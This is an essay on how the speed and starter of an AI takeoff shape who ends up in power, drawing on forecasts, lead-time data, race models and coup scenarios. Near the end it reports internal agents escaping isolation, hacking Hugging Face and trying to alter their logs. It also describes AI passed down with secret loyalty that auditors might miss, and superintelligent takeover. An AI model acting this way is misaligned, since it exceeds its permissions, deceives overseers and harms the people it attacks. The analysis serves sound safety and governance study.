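More capable AI speeds up a takeoff only if the extra work it does leads to finished results. Sandberg expected slow progress in some fields to delay gains in others, and a slow step in a single project can likewise delay the rest.

Suppose a firm's programmers use AI to write code three times as fast, and writing code is 40% of the work behind a software release. If the rest of the work goes no faster, the firm can produce only 36% more releases, by Amdahl's law. Even instant coding would raise releases by only 67%.

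Testing could hold back laboratory science. If AI lets scientists think of hypotheses faster than they can test them, the backlog grows, which would be consistent with Hanson's point about "grunge work" and More's about slow experiments.

Delays like these matter less inside an AI company, which can use a better training program without releasing it. Its experiments run on computers, though they still have to wait for chips. AI can also take over some of the steps that now cause delays, as it has with code review at Anthropic.

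AI performance on everyday work can lag far behind benchmark results. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared METR-style extrapolations with figures that OpenAI and Google published about real tasks done inside the companies. The extrapolated time horizon at 80% success was 26.7 hours, which was 133 times OpenAI's figure (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes). When Naam compared the same models on both measures, the gaps shrank to 33 and 41 times.

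Some of the gap is expected, because METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, whereas a real request may be vague or even impossible. A constant gap also wouldn't affect the growth rate. But Naam found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than extrapolated. This is the best evidence against using METR's trend to predict when superintelligence will arrive, though it covers only a few months and excludes Anthropic, which hasn't published comparable data.

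Epoch AI's own trial supports the same conclusion. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from Epoch's work. None of them, including the two that score highest on Epoch's index, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

### Forecasts of takeoff length

The AI Futures Project publishes the most detailed forecasts and revises them often. Its 2025 scenario, *AI 2027*, had AI go from fully automated coding to superintelligence during 2027. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) found that measured progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. At that pace, the takeoff would last roughly a year and a half, from late 2027 to mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo later raised the figure to about 75%, which would stretch a one-year takeoff to 16 months.

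*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) forecasts when an "Automated Coder" will arrive. This is an AI so good that the leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The forecasts assume that AI developers go as fast as they can.

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
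| Brendan Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Eli Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

These dates mark the start of a takeoff and give little information about its length. But the August update changed the forecast length too. The model now includes the training needed to put software improvements to use, which makes very fast takeoffs less likely.

METR's assessment of Anthropic then shortened the forecasts considerably. Even Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive of the three, had given less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by 1.7 times or more in November 2026. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect an AI that can replace a company's whole human research staff to arrive in 2027. They give a 35 to 65% chance that AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks will arrive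 before 2028. If both arrive in 2027, they will be less than a year apart. The update also cites a simple model by Davidson in which superintelligence arrives in about a year if better software alone can sustain the explosion.

One redacted report was the biggest reason for this revision, so the new dates depend heavily on METR's estimate. A group that moves its forecasts this far in three months should probably not be very confident in the new ones either. The revisions have gone in both directions, since progress was slower than *AI 2027* predicted for most of the period before the report.

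Others revised their forecasts too. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that Christiano now thinks AIs could take over within 6 to 12 months, and that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects superintelligence by 2030. In 2018, Christiano expected the economy to double over four years first, but his new forecast leaves hardly any time for that.

Clemmensen's takeoff of hours or weeks looks less likely than it did in 1998. It requires an AI, or a person with a computer, to go from unremarkable to overwhelming almost at once. Developers have instead spent years building AI that is already very good at research but still needs people. The final stage could still take only weeks if k approaches one, but it would follow a long, visible acceleration.

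A takeoff lasting several decades also looks less likely, because growth would have to slow greatly from its present rate. Sandberg's decade-long takeoff is still possible if judgement, chips or physical experiments limit AI progress, and Naam's figures give some reason to expect that. The record is consistent with a takeoff of anywhere from a few months to about ten years, measured from the point at which AI can do nearly all AI research.

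## How does the choice of starter and speed change what happens next?

Whether a takeoff lasts a few months or ten years could greatly affect which people or machines end up in charge. It also matters whether one company or a whole industry starts it. Writers often pair small initiators with fast takeoffs and large ones with slow takeoffs, but other combinations are possible.

### Four combinations

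Clemmensen's spike has a small initiator and a sudden takeoff, while Sandberg's swell has a large initiator and a gradual one. A lone programmer needs speed because they stay ahead only if the takeoff ends before anyone can copy the work. A swell is slower because thousands of researchers in different fields need years to publish, read and test one another's results.

A large initiator could be fast if people didn't have to read about each improvement before it spread. In the distributed hard takeoff that Vinge favoured in 1998, billions of small devices become superhuman together. The devices would already have to exist, and a better method would have to spread between them without anyone approving each step. This is less strange than it was in 1998, since many people now let manufacturers update their phones automatically. But a manufacturer that controls the updates would be a good candidate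 for the initiator, and that initiator would be small.

A small initiator could also lead a slow takeoff, if one firm stayed ahead for years. Kokotajlo (2019) defended this possibility in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*. The usual objection is that trade and technology theft would spread the gains before one project could dominate, and Kokotajlo answered it mainly by analogy with historical cases. A one-year lead is worth more as progress speeds up, so a firm that kept one might become dominant without a sudden jump.

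Such a firm would have to pay its bills for years while keeping its best tools to itself, a problem Hanson raised with UberTool. The large AI companies of 2026 partly solve this by selling models slightly weaker than their best.

### A three-month lead

Suppose two projects follow the same path and one is three months ahead. If takeoff lasts one month, the leader finishes two months before the other project's takeoff begins. If takeoff lasts ten years, the three-month lead is only 2.5% of that time, so the two takeoffs overlap almost entirely.

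*Superintelligence 6*, part of an online reading group's notes on Bostrom's book, gives his three classes of takeoff: fast (minutes, hours or days), moderate (months or years) and slow (decades or centuries). *Superintelligence 7*, from the same notes (KatjaGrace, 2014), reports that leading projects in the past were typically a few months to a few years ahead of their rivals. A fast takeoff would therefore usually produce a single superintelligence, and a slow one several. Most current forecasts fall in the moderate class, where the result depends on the length of the lead.

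A follower that begins before the leader finishes may still end up far behind. In the 20-month takeoff with r = 2, each doubling of software efficiency takes less time than the last. If the follower starts three months after the leader and stays three months behind, the leader's software is about 1.4 times as efficient when the follower starts. When the leader completes its tenth doubling, the follower has completed only five, so the leader's software is 32 times as efficient. With r = 1, the ratio would stay at about 1.4, and with a lower r it would shrink.

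*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) uses estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9. If r stayed in that range and no other bottleneck appeared, AI progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half of full automation. A three-month lead would then equal 30 months of progress at today's pace.

The number of superintelligences also depends on who controls the copies. KatjaGrace points out that the copies of one AI could together be far more capable than humanity without acting as a unit, because their developer might sell them to many organisations with different goals. A single winning design could thus lead to Sandberg's world of many superintelligences, and would lead to Clemmensen's world of one only if the copies worked together or one owner controlled them all.

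### How long are real leads?

Outsiders can measure the lead that closed models have over open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) found that on 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from China, was 93 days behind. He compared it with Claude Fable 5.1, the first publicly available closed model to have reached its score on an index that covers several years of models. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

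Kimi's lag was only 64 days when its weights came out on 4 November. By this method, a lag grows by one day every day until somebody releases a better open model, so an average is more informative than the lag on a single date. Epoch AI, using its own index, found an average lag of four months since January 2026.

A three-month lead would cover a quarter of a 12-month software takeoff and all of a three-month one. However, the first company's lead over the second can be shorter than the lead of closed models over open ones. OpenAI roughly matched Anthropic's best public model within eight days of its release.

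Release dates are also poor evidence of when a company first had a model. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. Suppose Anthropic had used Fable 5.1 internally for two months before releasing it, and Kimi's Chinese developer had waited one month. The true gap when the Kimi weights came out would then have been about 94 days instead of 64. If Kimi's developer had waited longer than Anthropic, the true gap would have been smaller than 64 days. This error matters most in a fast takeoff, when a few weeks of private progress could exceed the whole public lead.

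Large resources have not produced long leads in AI so far. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) reports that the United States had about ten times as much AI computing infrastructure as China, and attracted $109 billion of private AI investment in 2024 compared with China's $9.3 billion. Yet China quickly narrowed the gap in capabilities, partly because developers everywhere learned to train models more efficiently. This is good evidence about leads while people do most of the research, but weaker evidence about a period when the leader's AI does the research and the follower's AI can't.

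### From a lead to a singleton

A lead matters most if the leader can make it permanent. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) describes a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, called a singleton. The singleton can prevent any threat to its supremacy and control the major features of its domain, such as taxes and the division of territory. It could be a democratic world republic, a dictatorship or a superintelligent machine. It need not make its society uniform, and might enforce a few basic rules while leaving people to run their own lives.

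Bostrom argues that a faster takeoff leaves the leader further ahead of its rivals. If the gap is large enough, the leader has a decisive strategic advantage and can make its temporary lead last by stopping everyone else from catching up, especially in technologies that matter for its security.

Whoever can stop the others may choose not to, though. The United States made a similar choice from 1945 to 1949, when it was the only country with atomic bombs and didn't use them to take over the world. According to Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, John von Neumann wanted to attack the Soviet Union in 1947, before it had atomic bombs.

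Bostrom thought a superintelligence would be more likely than a human group to use such an advantage. One reader commenting on KatjaGrace's summary suggested that a government would refuse a gamble with equal chances of world domination and destruction, while an AI that was not averse to risk might accept it. Another doubted that the bombs would have been enough, because the Soviet Union had already survived losing much of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942.

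In his debate with Yudkowsky, Hanson replied to the whole argument that leaks and trade would spread a project's gains before it got that far. He also doubted that one clever idea could create the gap. KatjaGrace quotes him recalling that in nine years as an AI researcher he never saw a choice of architecture make a huge difference compared with other reasonable choices, and that getting many details right mattered more.

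The reasoning models of 2024 greatly sped up progress on Epoch AI's index, so at least in this case one idea made a large difference, contrary to what Hanson expected. But the idea also spread quickly, and Hanson was right that such ideas leak. By Raschka's count, DeepSeek published the weights of its reasoning model R1 only 130 days after a closed model had first reached the same score.

Christiano argued for diffusion in a guest contribution to Katja Grace's post. A small group with better technology normally still does less research than the rest of the world, so the world overtakes it. The group usually does better by selling its technology, which becomes more useful as more people use it. Christiano estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need roughly a 10,000-fold rise in productivity to outcompete everyone else, which he thought conceivable but unlikely.

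AI companies are much larger now, and by the same arithmetic one with a $100 billion budget would need only a hundredfold rise. The leader also might not have to outproduce the world. One reader argued that being stronger than the most important armies would be enough, and another cited Cortés and Pizarro, who each conquered an empire of millions with a few hundred men. Others objected that both men had local allies and that disease accounted for much of their success. Kokotajlo replied that an AI could find local allies too.

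How large a lead would be decisive is still in dispute. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, who thinks "a lead of mere months could be decisive" in a rapid intelligence explosion. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, reply that very advanced AI might give its owner a decisive advantage over rivals with today's AI, but not over rivals whose AI is only slightly worse. Military strength may also depend mostly on large numbers of weapons such as drones, which have to be manufactured.

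Months could be enough if the leader can win with software alone, for example by breaking into its rivals' computers. If it has to build an army first, the others will probably have time to catch up while it builds the factories.

### What fear of the leader does

A lead can be dangerous even if it wouldn't be decisive, because rivals may believe it would be. Astral Codex Ten describes a scenario where everybody expects the United States to reach superintelligence three months before China. China might then have to choose between accepting defeat and doing something dramatic, such as bombing American data centres. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) adds that AI capabilities are much harder to count than planes and missiles, so two countries could go to war with each expecting to win.

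Spying might calm such fears by shortening leads, and Rendall and colleagues cite analysts who expect espionage to make any advantage temporary. But it is uncertain how much time a stolen program would save. Bostrom suggested that a follower who could monitor the leader closely might still need months to change its approach. A reader of KatjaGrace's summary asked why a government with a copy of the code couldn't just run it. A government could run a stolen LLM if it also had the weights and enough chips.

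Fear of losing also affects how carefully each project works. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this effect mathematically, with n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins, so cutting safety helps a team to win. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

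Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team would gain by changing only its own.

The calculation is short if nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. All teams then choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of a rival is worth se, so the team gains εse/μ. It also makes a disaster more likely in the cases where it would have won anyway, which costs it ε/n. The gain and the cost are equal when

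s = μ ÷ (en)

or s = 1 if the formula gives a higher number. More teams and more enmity both make everyone less careful. A larger μ makes them more careful, because differences in skill then matter more than cutting corners.

This table gives the chance of disaster in the model at maximum enmity (e = 1).

| What each team knows | 2 teams, μ = 2 | 5 teams, μ = 2 | 2 teams, μ = 10 | 5 teams, μ = 10 |
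|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own | 33% | 67% | 1.3% | 0.5% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 10% | 22% |

More knowledge of the teams' capabilities usually makes the race more dangerous. When all capabilities are public, the best team's safety level equals its lead over the second team divided by e, the level of enmity between teams. At maximum enmity (e = 1), a lead of 0.3 allows a safety level of 0.3. A close rival forces the leader to take risks, and close races are more common with more teams.

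When skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability, an extra team can make the race safer, because only weak teams take big risks and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one. When enmity between teams is low, the race can also be safer if all teams know each other's capabilities than if each knows only its own.

In the model, OpenAI and Anthropic moved towards the bottom row of the table when they published their loss curves in late 2026. Publishing might still be a good idea, since the model leaves out most of what companies could do with the information. Armstrong and colleagues themselves warn that secrecy can hinder trust and make agreements harder to reach.

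The model also leaves out how long the takeoff lasts. It assumes that the first AI will be so powerful that coming second is worth little, which fits a sudden takeoff much better than a gradual one. In a ten-year takeoff, the second company could still have a good business, and companies could learn to be careful from another's accident before anyone had won.

### Software, chips and the whole industrial chain

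The number of participants can change during a takeoff, depending on what AI is improving. Tom Davidson, Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill of Forethought distinguished three kinds of takeoff in *Three types of intelligence explosion* (2025). In a software explosion, AI improves programs, data and training methods while using existing chips. In the second kind, AI also designs better chips. In the third, AI and robots also expand the industrial chain that makes them, including the mines, power plants and factories.

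One company could carry out the first kind largely in its own data centres. Better chips would require chip designers, chip factories and the makers of the factories' machines to cooperate, and these are separate companies in several countries. Expanding the whole industrial chain would involve a large part of the world economy. Each additional participant could copy some of the technology, charge more for its contribution or refuse to help.

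The wider loops are also slower because they depend on factories as well as programs. This is a physical reason for the usual pairing of small initiators with fast takeoffs and large initiators with slow ones. A single company can improve software quickly, but expanding industry takes many organisations and a lot of time.

The dispute about experiments on a fixed number of chips is therefore also about who takes part. The leading company may not need anyone else's agreement if experiments can stay small. But if they have to grow along with the largest training runs, the company will have to wait for more or better chips, which will give chipmakers and their governments a say in what happens next.

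A takeoff could also begin with software and move on to industry. A company with a long lead in software might use it to take control of its suppliers. If the lead were short, the company could lose its position to a country with slightly worse AI but many more factories and robots.

### How a small group could seize power

A takeoff that thousands of people started could still end with a few of them in control. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) examines how that might happen. Even a dictator today needs soldiers to obey orders, officials to run the government and workers to keep the economy going. AI that could do all these jobs would remove the need for these people's cooperation.

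The AI might be openly loyal to the leader. In one of Forethought's examples, a head of state insists that military robots follow the commander-in-chief, and the army deploys them in a hurry during a crisis, without clear rules for illegal orders. The robots might then obey illegal orders that human soldiers could refuse.

The loyalty could also be secret. In this scenario, a company's chief executive first replaces the staff with AI that obeys only the chief executive. This AI builds a new generation that looks normal but is secretly loyal to the same person, and each generation passes the loyalty to the next. Eventually the company supplies AI to the military. Auditors might miss the secret loyalty because the company's AI is much better than theirs. The chief executive wouldn't need to control the whole army, since a few battalions have been enough for some past coups.

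A small group might not need to place its AI in the government. If it alone had AI that was far better than people at hacking and designing weapons, it could take over other people's military systems or build its own. During a fast takeoff, a model used internally for months before its release could be far more capable than the models already available to the public.

All these scenarios require AI much more advanced than today's, and some also require governments to automate their armies, so the danger depends partly on decisions that governments have not yet made. Forethought considers the danger serious even with several leading projects, and much greater with only one. It recommends that militaries buy AI from more than one supplier, that outsiders test models for secret loyalties, and that developers share their best AI with several independent groups.

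This advice conflicts with the race model, in which merging teams is the most useful way to reduce their number. A merger would remove some of the pressure to cut corners but would also give the merged project's managers more power. Forethought recommends avoiding a single centralised project unless it is necessary to reduce other risks. A merger looks most attractive when misaligned AI is the main worry and governments can watch the merged project closely.

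### Warning and correction

In Clemmensen's spike, people get almost no warning. He thought the first superintelligence might stay hidden, and that people who noticed it might try to shut down every computer network. Nearly all economic activity would depend on the networks by then, so a shutdown would cause havoc. It also probably wouldn't work once the superintelligence controlled more than a few computers.

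A swell gives years of warning, much of it public, because its participants publish results and sell products. A sudden distributed takeoff gives much less, because people might see the network growing and still miss the moment when its parts begin to work together.

If one firm leads for years, there is plenty of warning, but most of it may stay inside the firm, and outsiders might learn of an explosion late. Chan and colleagues therefore want governments to consider requiring AI companies to report how much of their research AI does and how fast it is progressing.

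Warning helps only if people can act in time. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* predicts that AI will bring a century of technological progress within a few years, and a rapid series of decisions that would be hard to reverse. If a century of progress took five years, a law that took two years to pass would come after the equivalent of 40 years of change. Some dangers would also speed up more than the defences against them. AI could help design both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine and give it to each patient.

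A recent incident at OpenAI shows why people may need time to correct mistakes. According to Chan and colleagues, about 1,200 of the company's internal agents were supposed to complete cybersecurity tests in isolation. The agents instead set up a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission and broke into the AI company Hugging Face to obtain private information. They also tried to alter the records of their actions. In a gradual takeoff, developers can study such a failure and change how they train and contain the next model. If takeoff lasted three weeks, much more capable successors might be running before the investigators had finished.

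The number of superintelligences also affects whether mistakes can be corrected. Bostrom notes that when a single country goes wrong, other countries may limit the damage by overtaking it, invading it, taking in its emigrants or setting an example that encourages reform. These checks can't work against a bad singleton, because nothing independent remains outside it. But a good singleton could prevent arms races that a world of many superintelligences might be unable to stop. Sudden takeoffs with a small initiator are therefore the biggest gamble, since they are the most likely to produce a singleton and leave the least time to improve it beforehand.

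### Whose values?

In a swell, the superintelligences would probably reflect a mixture of values, because many companies, governments and customers would influence them. The mixture might not be fair, since people without money or votes would have little influence. A firm that led for years could impose its managers' values, but employees, customers and governments would have time to object. In a sudden distributed takeoff, the programs that copied themselves most successfully might determine the values without anyone choosing them.

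The outcome of a spike depends most on the character of whoever starts it. Clemmensen worried in 1996 that the first human collaborators might have an elitist, racist, fascist, communist or fundamentalist agenda. The new mind might then "do something weird" until it "outgrows" those ideas.

He thought the outgrowing would happen in any case. He argued that a group might spend years designing a good superintelligence, then hear from the machine that it would have been good anyway, or find that it turned out bad regardless. Another group might also finish first. He concluded that people should hurry, because delay would achieve nothing if the result was bad, and if it was good, delay would mean that some people died before they could benefit.

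His essay gives no reason why greater intelligence should change a mind's basic goals. A machine considering new goals has to judge them somehow, and if it judges them by its current goals, it will usually keep the current ones. A fascist superintelligence might drop its factual errors about race and still want a dictatorship. In Forethought's scenario of secret loyalties, each generation of AI deliberately preserves its founder's agenda in the next.

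Even if Clemmensen was right about the long run, the collaborators' agenda could do a lot of harm in the first few weeks, while the superintelligence was taking control of companies and machines. He counted this agenda among the early dangers that people might be able to do something about.
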